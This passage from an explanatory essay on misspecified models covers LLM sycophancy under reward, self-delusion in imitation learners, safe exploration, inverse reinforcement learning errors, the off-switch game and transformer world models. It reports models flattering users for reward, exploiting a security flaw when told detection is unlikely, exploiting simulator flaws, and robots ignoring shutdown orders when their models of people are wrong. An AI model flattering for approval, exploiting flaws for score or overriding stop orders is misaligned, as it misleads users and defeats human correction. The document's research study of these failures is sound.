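Xu and colleagues tested these predictions on models from several developers, including Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and GPT-5 Nano. In each round a user stated a false belief, for example that the earth is flat, and the model had to either agree or correct the user. It then received a score of 1 with probability p or q, and otherwise 0. Its instructions were to maximise this score and to check its history for what gets rewarded. The models were not retrained, so they could learn only from the previous ten rounds, which appeared in the prompt. For each of 100 combinations of p and q, Xu and colleagues did ten runs of 50 rounds and measured how often the model agreed with the user in the final ten rounds.

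The results fit the theory. When only honesty usually scored, the typical rate of agreement was close to zero for all six models. When only flattery usually scored, the models agreed almost all the time. When both usually scored, the results varied widely, and some runs stayed with flattery. When neither did, the models changed their answer most often.

It also fits simpler explanations. A model that repeats its last answer after a 1 and switches after a 0 would produce a similar pattern, because it tends to keep the same answer when both answers score well and keeps switching when both score badly. Missing data could also explain the runs that stayed with flattery, since after ten flattering answers in a row the prompt no longer contains evidence about honesty. To show that the models conflate honesty with unpopularity, one would have to ask them how often they expect the other answer to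 win approval. Xu and colleagues assumed the one-number belief and did not measure it.

Their second experiment is weaker. The models could report a security flaw for a certain 10 points or exploit it, which earned 100 points if they got away with it and lost 100 if they were caught. Exploiting the flaw has the higher expected score if the risk of being caught is below 45 per cent. One version of the prompt told the models that the risk was under 10 per cent and that they should rarely update this belief, "even after failures". They then nearly always exploited the flaw, even when they were caught every time. When the prompt put the risk above 90 per cent, they nearly always reported the flaw, even when there was no risk. These results show that the models followed their instructions, but they are little evidence of how a system would come to hold such a belief by itself.

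Xu and colleagues conclude from these results that safety is "a discrete phase determined by the agent's epistemic priors", which is a broad claim for a preprint whose agents choose between two actions. The preprint also applies the same equations to hallucination, the confident statement of falsehoods, by relabelling flattery as fluent falsehood and honesty as truth. It does prove that an agent with the right objective and unlimited feedback can still end up with the worse of two actions. Whether deployed language models flatter people for this reason is an open question.

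### Actions mistaken for evidence

Unlike the flatterer, which learns only from the results of its actions, some systems also treat the actions themselves as evidence. A sequence model, such as a language model, learns to predict the next item in a sequence from the items before it. Engineers can train one on recordings of an expert, then have it do whatever it predicts the expert would do next. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog, to explain what can go wrong.

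The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box, so in the recordings every opened box contains the prize. The sequence model learns this regularity perfectly, but it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random when it has to act. Its choice then becomes part of the sequence, where it looks exactly like a choice by the expert. The model therefore infers that the prize is in the box it picked and predicts a win with certainty, although the true probability is ½.

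Ortega and colleagues call this a delusion. Let θ be the hidden fact (where the prize is), a the action and o the outcome. A model that treats its own action as an observation computes

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The middle factor is the evidence contained in the choice of somebody who knows θ. The model's own guess contains no such evidence, so the factor has to go:

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

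The notation do(a) comes from the theory of causation and means that the agent set the action itself, without being influenced by θ.

A slot machine with five levers shows how an imitator can go wrong over time by treating its own actions as the expert's. The best lever pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert pulls the best lever 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. When the imitator pulls a lever and gets nothing, the odds that this lever is the best, rather than any particular other lever, should fall to a third of what they were. But if the imitator treats its own pull as the expert's, it also multiplies those odds by six, so each failure doubles them.

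Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each method. In one run, the deluded imitator pulled the same wrong lever 19 times and won five times. In another it mostly pulled a different wrong lever, and in the third it found the best one. With the corrected formula, the imitator was mostly pulling the best lever by the end of each run. Six runs only illustrate the difference, which the arithmetic of the odds explains.

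The imitator predicts the expert's recordings correctly, so the cause here is not a mis-specified model, and neither more recordings nor a richer model class would help. Ortega and colleagues instead propose a training procedure similar to Dagger, with an expert who knows the hidden fact. They considered the problem unsolved in 2021 for cases where only recordings are available. The problem disappears if the imitator can observe what the expert knew, as it could if the boxes were made of glass.

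The same confusion can arise between one round of training and the next. Ortega and colleagues point out that if a language model's output ends up in the data used to train it again, the new training will confirm its mistakes.

### The cost of finding out

To correct a false belief about an untried action, an agent usually has to try it or ask somebody who knows. The flatterer loses at most one approval by answering honestly, but a cleaning robot that tries a wet mop in an electrical outlet may destroy itself. Rare dangers are especially hard to measure. To be 95 per cent confident that an action destroys the robot less than once in 1,000 tries, engineers need about 3,000 tries without an accident. If the true risk is exactly one in 1,000, there is a 95 per cent chance that they lose a robot during those tries.

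*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) defines safe exploration to mean that every policy the agent tries while learning must be safe, not just the final one. The agent must also stay out of states from which it can no longer avoid danger. For example, a car at 30 m/s that needs 63 m to stop is already unsafe 50 m from a wall, because it can't stop in time.

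One way to avoid real accidents is to train the agent in a simulator. This works only as far as the simulator is accurate, and an agent can learn to exploit the simulator's flaws, as did the agent that learned to make fireballs disappear in a simulated *Doom*. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) adds that for many tasks nobody can simulate people accurately, and that safety matters most in tasks that involve people.

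Engineers can also train an agent on human demonstrations first, so it begins with a person's habits instead of random actions. According to Saunders and colleagues, this makes the start of learning much safer, but any deviation from what the person would do can still be dangerous, and later reinforcement learning may bring back the behaviour the demonstrations avoided.

### A human veto

Saunders and colleagues tested another method and counted the harm done during learning. Their agents learned three Atari games, and the researchers declared one event in each game a catastrophe. The catastrophes were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. For the first 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame, blocked each catastrophic action, replaced it with a safe one and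 gave the agent a penalty. A neural network then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over the blocking for another 12 to 24 hours. The researchers set the network to block in doubtful cases too.

Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the veto, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, a 50-fold reduction that still leaves about 100 deaths per million frames. The catastrophes in this game were more varied, and the agent found situations in which the blocking network failed.

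A comparison group of agents got the penalty but no blocking. In Pong and Road Runner the penalty was larger than anything the agent could gain in a game, so one catastrophe should have been enough to teach it to avoid them. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than the agents without oversight, but they never stopped completely. Saunders and colleagues traced the problem in Pong to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old knowledge as it trains on new data. As the agent got better at avoiding the bottom of the screen, its recent data contained fewer examples of the penalty, until it forgot the danger and had to learn it again.

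The method has limits. A person could prevent every catastrophe in the experiment at the last moment, but no one can do that for a car that is already too close to a wall. The game also had to run slowly enough for the person to react. For some other Atari games, Saunders and colleagues estimated that the person would have to watch for years.

### Exploration within limits

Recent methods replace the person with a cautious policy that takes over when exploration becomes too risky. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, obtain this policy from past data or from a simulator. It may perform poorly, but it has to be safe. Before each action a in situation s, the agent checks whether

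C + γᵗ · Q(s, a) < d

Here C is the harm done so far in this attempt, d is the total harm allowed, t is the number of steps taken and γ is the discount on later harm. Q is a pessimistic estimate of the harm still to come if the agent takes the action and then hands control to the cautious policy. It includes a penalty for every step at which the agent's model of the world is uncertain. If the sum is below d, the agent may explore. Otherwise the cautious policy takes over. Ignoring the discount, a robot that is allowed 10 euros of damage and has done 4 can take an action if Q is 5 euros, but not if Q is 7.

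The agent plans its exploration inside a learned simulator, with an extra reward for visiting places where the simulator's predictions are uncertain. A simulated attempt ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over, and the agent then receives only the reward that policy could be expected to earn. It therefore learns to look for better behaviour that does not trigger a takeover. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected harm stays within the limit in every attempt, and that the agent's policy approaches the best safe one. They also report that their method was safer and performed better than earlier methods on simulated tasks, and that it worked on a real machine.

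Strict safety limits can keep a learner from finding better options. In *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026), a method for choosing treatments falls back on standard care when a new option seems too risky. As the permitted rate of violations rose, the method used standard care less often and found better treatments. Possible errors in the method's estimates also count towards the permitted rate. If violations are permitted 5 per cent of the time, and the safety check relies on four estimates that may each be wrong 1 per cent of the time, only 1 per cent is left for exploration. With a very low limit, the method may never try anything but standard care.

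However, safety and exploration do not always conflict. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) compares two methods on a map of Martian terrain. The new method certified 1,979 places as safe with no violations, while the older one certified 674 with one violation. The difference in violations could easily be chance, but the new method clearly did not stay safe by keeping close to the start.

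A safety guarantee over many rounds requires a very small risk of error in each round. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that all policies tried over T rounds keep a safety margin with probability at least 1 − Tδ, where δ is the chance of a bad estimate in one round. For 99 per cent confidence over 1,000 rounds, δ must be at most one in 100,000.

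All these proofs rest on assumptions about the world. According to *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), methods that use a fallback to avoid all violations generally assume that no single step can do unlimited harm and that the fallback meets the safety limit by a known margin. Wendl and colleagues assume that small changes in the situation have small effects, with known bounds, and that the world's true behaviour always lies within the range that is plausible under the agent's model.

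A mis-specified model can violate the last assumption without warning. The car that could learn only straight lines had narrow intervals, and a safety check based on them would let it explore at motorway speeds with less than half the gap it needs.

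## What happens when the wrong model is a model of people?

The car that had to stop and the agent that had to dodge fireballs were both given the right objective, but for many tasks nobody can write the objective down. A household robot should leave the kitchen the way its owner likes it, but few owners could list everything this involves. The robot could instead work out what people want by watching what they do. To do this, it needs a model of how people's wants relate to their behaviour, and if that model is wrong, the robot learns the wrong objective.

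### Inferring wants from choices

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for a policy that earns a lot of it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from somebody's behaviour and looks for the reward that explains it. Steinhardt and Evans describe the usual method in a 2017 essay on its pitfalls. The system knows which actions are possible in each situation and where they are likely to lead. It observes a person take action a₁ in situation s₁, a₂ in s₂ and so on, and gives each candidate reward R the probability

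P(R | data) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

P(R) is the prior probability of R. The other factors are the probabilities that a person who wanted R would have acted in this way, and they have to come from a behavioural model, an assumption about how people's wants lead to their actions. One common assumption is the Boltzmann rule, by which the probability of a choice rises exponentially with its value:

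P(a | s, R) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s, b))

Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect from taking action a and then acting as well as possible, and the sum runs over all available actions b. The number β describes how reliably people pick the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at very high β they almost always choose the best. With β = 1 and two options, a person picks the better one 73 per cent of the time if it is worth 1 point more, and 95 per cent if it is worth 3 points more.

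### Doughnuts and fruit

Suppose an office worker walks past a table of fruit and doughnuts every afternoon. All things considered, he values fruit 1 point more, but the doughnuts are tempting and he takes one 70 per cent of the time. A system that applies the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 infers that

value of doughnut − value of fruit = ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85

The system's 95 per cent interval for this difference is 0.85 ± 0.43 after 100 afternoons and 0.85 ± 0.04 after 10,000. As with the car's braking distance, more data makes the system more confident in a wrong answer.

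Unlike the car, this system makes accurate predictions. It predicts that he will take a doughnut 70 per cent of the time, and he does. More tests at the same table would not show that the system has inferred the opposite of his real preference.

If the system then orders his food to maximise the reward it has inferred, it will order only doughnuts. When he chose for himself, he ate fruit on three days out of ten, so a system that imitated him would do less harm than one that maximises the inferred reward.

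### Good predictions do not guarantee correct values

Steinhardt and Evans base their argument on the difference between what a system can observe and what it has to infer. Training rewards a system for predicting people's actions, which it can check against the data. Nobody directly observes the values behind those actions, so the system can't check its inferences about them. A system with a wrong model of human behaviour can therefore predict actions well and still infer the wrong values.

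In some of their cases, the system is wrong about what a person knows. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a system that assumes she knew the opening hours will conclude that she wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting his password, a system that assumes he remembers it may infer that he enjoys resetting it. The system can also be wrong about what a person can do. If it believes she could have taken an action when she couldn't, it may conclude that she strongly prefers to avoid that action. Even deciding what counts as an action requires assumptions. If a pilot hits back by reflex when attacked, it is debatable whether the blow reveals anything about his values.

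In one numerical example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. She loses 1 point for working and earns a reward R for finishing. The system has to infer R. Finishing early is slightly better, so a perfectly rational person would either do the task on the first day or never do it. Alice cares about the task but leaves it until the last day.

After six days, a system that assumed she was rational apart from random mistakes was very confident that she did not care about the task. When she finished it, the system attributed her whole record to random mistakes, and its estimate of R returned to just above its starting value. A second system allowed for hyperbolic discounting, in which people give much more weight to effort today than to effort tomorrow, so starting tomorrow always looks better. This system never became confident that she did not care.

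Long-term plans cause a different problem. Suppose somebody does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that models her as enjoying boring tasks predicts her actions correctly on 99 of the 100 days, while a system that models her goal correctly but wrongly predicts that she will rest on two of the days is right on only 98. Training for accuracy would select the first system, even though it is wrong about her motive. The mistake shows only when a shortcut to the goal appears and the system predicts that she will ignore it.

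A model can be closer to the truth and still predict less accurately. Steinhardt and Evans accept that it is reasonable to expect a system that correctly modelled her goal to be better at predicting finer details, such as which parts of the task she does first. But they point to the history of language modelling. Linguists describe sentences as trees, yet programs that treated a sentence as a simple chain of words predicted the next word better than programs built around trees.

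Steinhardt and Evans's hardest case is Bob, who smokes and would go on smoking even if an effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. The theory that Bob values smoking correctly predicts his behaviour in many imaginary situations. People who know about addiction may still judge that he does not value it, and that a helpful system should not offer him cigarettes at random moments. No amount of data about what Bob would do can show whether he values smoking. Steinhardt and Evans suggest that the choices people make after long reflection may be a better guide to their values, but say that turning this idea into a safe algorithm is an open problem.

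### Which errors do the standard models tolerate?

No behavioural model will ever be exactly right, so it matters how wrong one can be before the inference fails. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answered this for the three most common assumptions: that people follow the Boltzmann rule, that they always act optimally, and that they maximise their reward plus a bonus for keeping their actions random (maximal causal entropy).

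They used two standards of success. The weaker one requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true reward. The stronger one requires both rewards to rank all policies in the same order, which matters because a real system rarely finds the best policy. The table lists the errors that each assumption tolerates when the system has unlimited data.

| Assumed behaviour | Best policies still correct | Whole ranking still correct |
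|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | No errors tolerated | Not guaranteed even if the assumption is true |
| Boltzmann rule | Any error, if people sometimes take every action and take the best ones most often | Only a wrong β |
| Reward plus randomness bonus | Some errors, with no simple description | Only a wrong size of bonus |

The Boltzmann rule does well by the weaker standard. If a person picks the best option 60 per cent of the time and otherwise chooses at random, the rule misdescribes how she chooses but still identifies what she likes best. It fails for the office worker because the option he chooses most often is not the one he likes best. In his case, a wrong β would change only the size of the inferred preference. With β = 2, the system would infer a difference of 0.42 instead of 0.85 and still rank doughnuts first.

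None of the three assumptions tolerates an error in the discount (how much less a person cares about later rewards) or in what the person's actions lead to. Skalse and Abate found the result about the discount surprising, since researchers usually choose this number somewhat arbitrarily. But they noted that both standards require an exact match, and that if the assumed discount was close to the real one, the inferred reward would presumably be similar to the true one.

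### Small errors and opposite rewards

A year later, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed that there is no such guarantee. It measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means they rank all policies in the same order, 1 means they rank them in the opposite order, and about 0.5 means they are practically unrelated. It proved that if the assumed discount differs from the real one at all, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible. This holds for all three behavioural models in the table, in any environment where actions make a difference.

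For example, suppose a woman can go straight home, which is worth 1 point to her, or visit a café first. She goes straight home. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.90 for her, but the system assumes 0.91. Under that assumption, her choice is consistent with a reward of 182 points for reaching the café and −200 for the walk home from there. The system would value the detour at 182 − 0.91 × 200 = 0 points, which is less than the 1 point for going straight home. At her real discount, the same detour would be worth 182 − 0.90 × 200 = 2 points, which is more. The system cannot rule this reward out from her behaviour, and if it adopted the reward and later used the correct discount, it would send her to the café.

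The example also shows a limit of the theorem, since it depends on large rewards that almost cancel out, and few people have preferences like that. If no reward could be larger than 10 points, the same error in the discount would change the value of the detour by at most 0.1, which matters only when the two routes are nearly equal in value. Skalse and Abate agree that excluding some rewards in advance might avoid the problem. The engineers would then have to make sure they had not excluded the true reward.

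The same is true of errors about the effects of actions. Skalse and Abate give the example of a slippery floor, where someone who tries to go right moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. The numbers below are one pair of rewards that fits their example.

| Actual movement | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
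| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery floor, trying to go right earns 1 point on average under both rewards, so people with either reward behave the same way. On a dry floor, they want opposite things. If the system doesn't account for the floor having been slippery, it may observe a person with reward B going right, infer reward A, and then carry her straight right on a dry floor, which she dislikes.

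Skalse and Abate also considered small errors in the observed behaviour itself. By the Boltzmann rule, a person who values doughnuts 0.01 points more than fruit takes a doughnut 50.25 per cent of the time, and a person who values fruit 0.01 points more takes one 49.75 per cent of the time. Their preferences are opposite, but it would take tens of thousands of observations to tell them apart. Neither person would mind much if the system got their preference wrong, and Skalse and Abate agree that the problem is not very worrying by itself. But they proved that requiring rewards to have a certain overall size does not remove it, because most of that size can come from parts of the reward that affect no choice. For example, if doughnuts are worth 10.01 points and fruit 10, the rewards are large but the preference is just as weak.

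### A more hopeful bound

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they first proved a negative result. When actions are continuous, any set of observations could have come from a person who behaves almost exactly as the system assumes, but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. Their proof constructs a person whose behaviour departs from the assumed model at precisely the actions the system happened to observe, a coincidence they consider unlikely in practice.

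Under milder conditions they proved that the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the behavioural model:

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · average of D(π* ‖ π̃)

Here θ* stands for the numbers that describe the true reward and θ̃ for the inferred ones. D is the KL divergence between how the person acts (π*) and how the system thinks somebody with the same wants would act (π̃). The constant c is larger when behaviour responds more sharply to changes in the reward. The main condition, strong log-concavity, means roughly that if raising a reward makes an action less likely, raising it further never makes the action more likely again. For example, somebody who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues found simple navigation tasks that violate the condition.

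The bound does not help the system at the doughnut table, because its behavioural model is very wrong. Under the Boltzmann rule, a man who values fruit 1 point more than a doughnut would take the doughnut 27 per cent of the time, but this man takes it 70 per cent of the time. The bound implies that a better model would help, though. Suppose the system assumes that temptation adds some number of points to the doughnut's value at the moment of choice. The true number is 1.85.

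| Temptation the system assumes | Inferred value of doughnut minus fruit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 1 | −0.15 |
| 1.5 | −0.65 |
| 1.85 | −1.00 |

A system that allows for only half of his temptation already ranks fruit first.

Hong and colleagues tested the relation in simulations. In one set, a simulated person had to cross a grid with lava to reach a goal, with a 30 per cent chance of slipping in an unintended direction at each step. Some simulated people underestimated the risk of slipping, while others cared too little about later rewards. In another set, the person had to land a spacecraft, and the system had to infer the landing pad's location. In each case, small errors in the behavioural model led to small errors in the inferred reward.

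The researchers also collected landings from ten real people, who tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a policy to imitate these landings, then gave the system behavioural models ranging from near-perfect piloting to this human policy. The closer the model was to the human policy, the more accurately the system located the pad.

This is encouraging but limited evidence. The system had to infer a single number, whereas describing a person's values would take a great many. The researchers also improved the behavioural model by mixing in the policy it was supposed to describe. Outside the laboratory, nobody has that policy for every possible set of wants.

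The two groups' theorems do not contradict each other, although one of Hong and colleagues' results gives a bound for a wrong discount, where Skalse and Abate found none. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward fits the data best, whereas the café example depends on many rewards fitting equally well. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real cases, and that nobody has shown how often strong log-concavity holds. They also object to measuring error by the distance between the numbers, since 0.01 and −0.01 are close together but describe opposite preferences.

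Even where the bound applies, it can be too loose to be useful. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 point and discounts of 0.90 and 0.91, it only guarantees that the divergence between real and assumed behaviour is below 4.4. In the doughnut example, a divergence of 0.4 was enough to reverse a preference. The hopeful result is a good reason to improve behavioural models, but it does not show that any particular model is good enough.

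### Learning people's biases from data

It would be convenient if the system could learn the behavioural model as well. At the doughnut table, it would have to estimate the temptation t together with the difference in value. But his choices determine only their sum:

(value of doughnut − value of fruit) + t = 0.85

This equation fits a man who prefers fruit by 1 point and faces a temptation of 1.85, a man who has no preference and faces a temptation of 0.85, and a man who just likes doughnuts. With temptation added, the model class contains the true model, but the data cannot distinguish it from the alternatives.

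According to Skalse and Abate, Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that a system cannot learn both the reward and the behavioural model from a single set of data, even if it prefers explanations that are simple overall. The simplest explanation of someone's behaviour is often that they want to do exactly what they do.

More varied data can help if we add an assumption about how the data are related. Suppose the office worker also orders some of his snacks a day ahead, and picks fruit for 73 per cent of those orders. If we assume that temptation has no effect a day ahead, he values fruit 1 point more, and the temptation at the table is 1.85. The data cannot confirm this assumption about people. Hong and colleagues report that researchers tried in 2019 to learn biases from behaviour across several similar tasks, and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

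Hong and colleagues cite a finding that when researchers know which bias a person has, his behaviour can reveal more about his reward than perfectly rational behaviour would. One reason is that a perfectly rational person always takes the fruit, whether it is worth slightly more to him or far more, while a person who makes mistakes makes fewer when more is at stake.

### Ignoring an order to stop

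A wrong model of people may also affect whether a system lets them correct it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) that a system unsure what people want has a reason to let them switch it off, because an order from its owner to stop is evidence that its plan was bad.

Suppose a robot is about to clear out a shed. It thinks this will probably gain its owner 10 points, but the shed may contain something precious, in which case clearing it would lose the owner 20 points. The robot also assumes that the owner will say "stop" 90 per cent of the time if the plan is harmful and 10 per cent of the time if it is not. Each order to stop therefore multiplies the robot's estimated odds of harm by nine. The robot stops if the plan's expected value falls below zero.

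| Initial probability of harm | Expected value after one order | After two orders |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −10.8 | −18.6 |
| 1% | 7.5 | −3.5 |
| 0% | 10 | 10 |

A robot that starts out too confident that its action is harmless ignores its owner's first order to stop but obeys the second. If its programmers left out the possibility of harm altogether, it will ignore every order, because it can only treat each one as the owner's mistake.

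Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a system tries to maximise a reward that only the person knows. Carey described scenarios in which an error in the set of rewards the system considers removes its incentive to follow a shutdown command. He argued that shutdown should rest on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small component that engineers have verified, not on the whole model of human wishes being right.

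Unconditional obedience has a drawback too, because people sometimes give orders by mistake. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that when people are not perfectly rational, a robot that infers their preferences can serve them better than one that follows every order literally. In the shed example, if the risk of harm really is 1 per cent, a single "stop" is probably a slip, and the robot does better on average by carrying on. But this advantage depends on the robot's model, and a robot with a wrong model can't tell whether the order it is overruling is mistaken or correct. Milli and colleagues found that performance suffers when the robot is wrong about which features of the world people care about or about how rational they are, and they suggested that robots should err on the side of obedience.

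### People with a wrong model of the system

People can also come to harm from a wrong model of the system that advises them. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctor who uses a program that predicts how long patients will live. The program learned from past patients, but its prediction does not account for which treatment the new patient will get. It predicts that the new patient will live two months. If the past patients had little treatment, a stronger treatment might help, but if they had the strongest one, it may be kinder to spare this patient the side effects. The right decision depends on what the doctor believes about the training data.

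The researchers simulated a perfectly rational doctor who chooses between a dose of 10 and a dose of 20, and picks the higher dose if she expects it to add more than 5 months. In a simplified calculation with their equations, an average patient survives 4 months without treatment, plus 1 month for each unit of the drug. Past patients received 12 units on average, so the program correctly predicts 16 months. A doctor who wrongly believes these patients received 30 units will conclude that 30 units added only 12 months, or 0.4 months per unit. She therefore expects the higher dose to add 4 months, when it would really add 10, and gives the lower one.

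Before she saw the prediction, this doctor was right about how well the drug works and would have chosen the higher dose, so a correct prediction made her decision worse. When her only error was about the drug's effect, however, the program's predictions corrected it and led to better treatment. Nyberg and colleagues point out that better information about the training data would remove the danger, but a better calibrated program or a more rational doctor would not. Their results come from simulated patients, simple linear equations and a doctor who sees one prediction, and they have not tested how real doctors revise their beliefs.

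### From a wrong model to a wrong objective

The doctor's objective was right throughout, since she wanted her patients to live longer. Her error passes the perfect-beliefs test because telling her the true doses would have been enough to correct her decision.

The system at the doughnut table is harder to classify. If its objective is to give the man what he values, and the inferred reward is only its current belief about that, then perfect beliefs would have prevented the harm. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning should work this way, since the system continues to treat the reward as unknown. But engineers may instead infer a reward once, fix it, and train a policy to maximise it. The reward is then the objective, and a better understanding of nutrition, or even of the man's regrets, would not change it. It might only make the system better at getting him to eat doughnuts. In that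 case, a wrong model of people has produced a wrong objective, and correcting the model does not help unless somebody also infers the reward again.

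## Do large language models fail in the same way?

The car that learned only from slow stops had no data from motorways. A large language model trains on a vast range of text, so we might expect it to have data about nearly everything and rarely need to extrapolate. This is hard to check on the leading systems, because outsiders rarely know what was in the training data and nobody has a complete description of the world the text is about. Researchers have therefore trained smaller networks of the same type on worlds simple enough to describe completely, then compared what the networks learned with the truth.

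### A map learned from taxi rides

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. They generated routes from records of taxi rides and wrote each one as a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as north, north-east, east. They then trained transformers to predict the next direction, just as a language model learns to predict the next word.

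Each of the three training sets contained one kind of route: shortest routes, routes that would be shortest if traffic slowed some streets, or random walks. After training, nearly 100 per cent of each network's predictions were legal turns. The network trained on shortest routes also found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new pairs of places.

Legal turns are weak evidence of a good map, though. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which each column holds 1,000 discs. A program that picks columns at random will make a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time, because columns are rarely full, but it has no record of the board. A stricter test compares two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The same continuations are legal after both, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same ones after each. On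 this test the random-walk network scored 0.50 out of 1, and the other two scored 0.10 and 0.05.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. It included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above other streets. To check whether occasional errors could explain these streets, they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one.

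They then replaced some of the networks' turns with random legal ones, to simulate detours, and let the networks find a new route to the destination. The table shows the percentage of rides that remained valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

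The shortest routes averaged about 38 turns, so if 1 per cent of turns are detours, only about a third of rides contain one. Since 31 per cent of rides failed, most rides with a detour must have failed. Like the careful driver's recordings, the shortest routes did not show how to get back after straying.

More data of the same kind did not help. The second training set had over ten times as many rides as the first, but a much larger network trained on it handled detours no better. The random walks helped because they took the taxi to places where a sensible driver would never have started.

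### A good map and a lost taxi

Another possible explanation for the random-walk network's errors is that its map is good but it sometimes loses track of where the taxi is. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) tested this in *World Modeling in Transformers* by examining the signals inside the network. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, when the taxi was there, they could tell from these signals at least nine times out of ten.

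They also showed that the network uses these signals. In 200 test cases, they replaced the signal for the taxi's position with the signal for a different intersection, one move from the destination. The network then chose the turn that would be correct from the new position 93 per cent of the time. When they inserted the signal for a random intersection, it chose that turn only 8 per cent of the time.

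The errors arise because the network stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns. If the signal for the taxi's true position becomes weak, the signal for another intersection can override it, and the network may make a turn that is legal at that other intersection but not at the taxi's true position. The signal was especially weak when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1 per cent of those in ordinary rides, compared with 5.4 per cent in the test used to draw the map.

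Beckmann and colleagues artificially strengthened the correct signal throughout their version of the detour test, and the success rate rose from 63 to 72 per cent. This supports their explanation, but more than a quarter of rides still failed. The finding also doesn't extend to the networks trained on shortest routes, which do seem to lack a good map. The researchers could reliably read only 13 and 17 per cent of intersections from those networks.

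The networks learned the map only when their training included varied routes, and even the network that learned it was unreliable in situations that its training rarely covered. Size did not make up for these gaps in training, since a smaller network trained on random walks completed 78 per cent of the detour rides, compared with 63 per cent for the large one.

### Orbits without gravity

A network can also predict its data almost perfectly without learning what produces them. In the seventeenth century, Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force of attraction between planet and sun:

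F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer to predict planets' positions in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new solar systems were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

They then fine-tuned it, continuing its training on a smaller dataset, to predict the force on each planet. Its predictions were poor, although a network that had learned Newton's account should do this well. When a program searched for the formula that best summarised the predictions, it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), in which the force does not depend on distance. The data did not cause the failure, because a simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law in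 all five samples.

A similar pattern appeared in networks trained on the board game Othello. When a network was fine-tuned to reconstruct the board, its reconstruction was often wrong but often had the same legal moves as the true board. Predicting the next move had required only partial information about the board, and the network had learned little more than that.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the orbit network failed because of how it was built. It received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, and at the start of training it treated neighbouring symbols as unrelated. Even after training on 20 billion symbols, it had learned only roughly which positions were close together, and without distances it could not compute the force. In a simplified version of the task, the paper's formula implies that doubling the number of symbols requires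 about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map of the positions.

The researchers therefore gave the network ordinary numbers and added noise to its training data so that small errors would not build up. It then learned to fit ellipses, like Kepler. When they also limited it to the most recent positions, it learned forces, like Newton, because those positions covered too little of the orbit for it to continue the curve. These assumptions are more general than the v² term that fixed the car example, but the researchers still chose them knowing that Newton's law needs only the current and previous positions.

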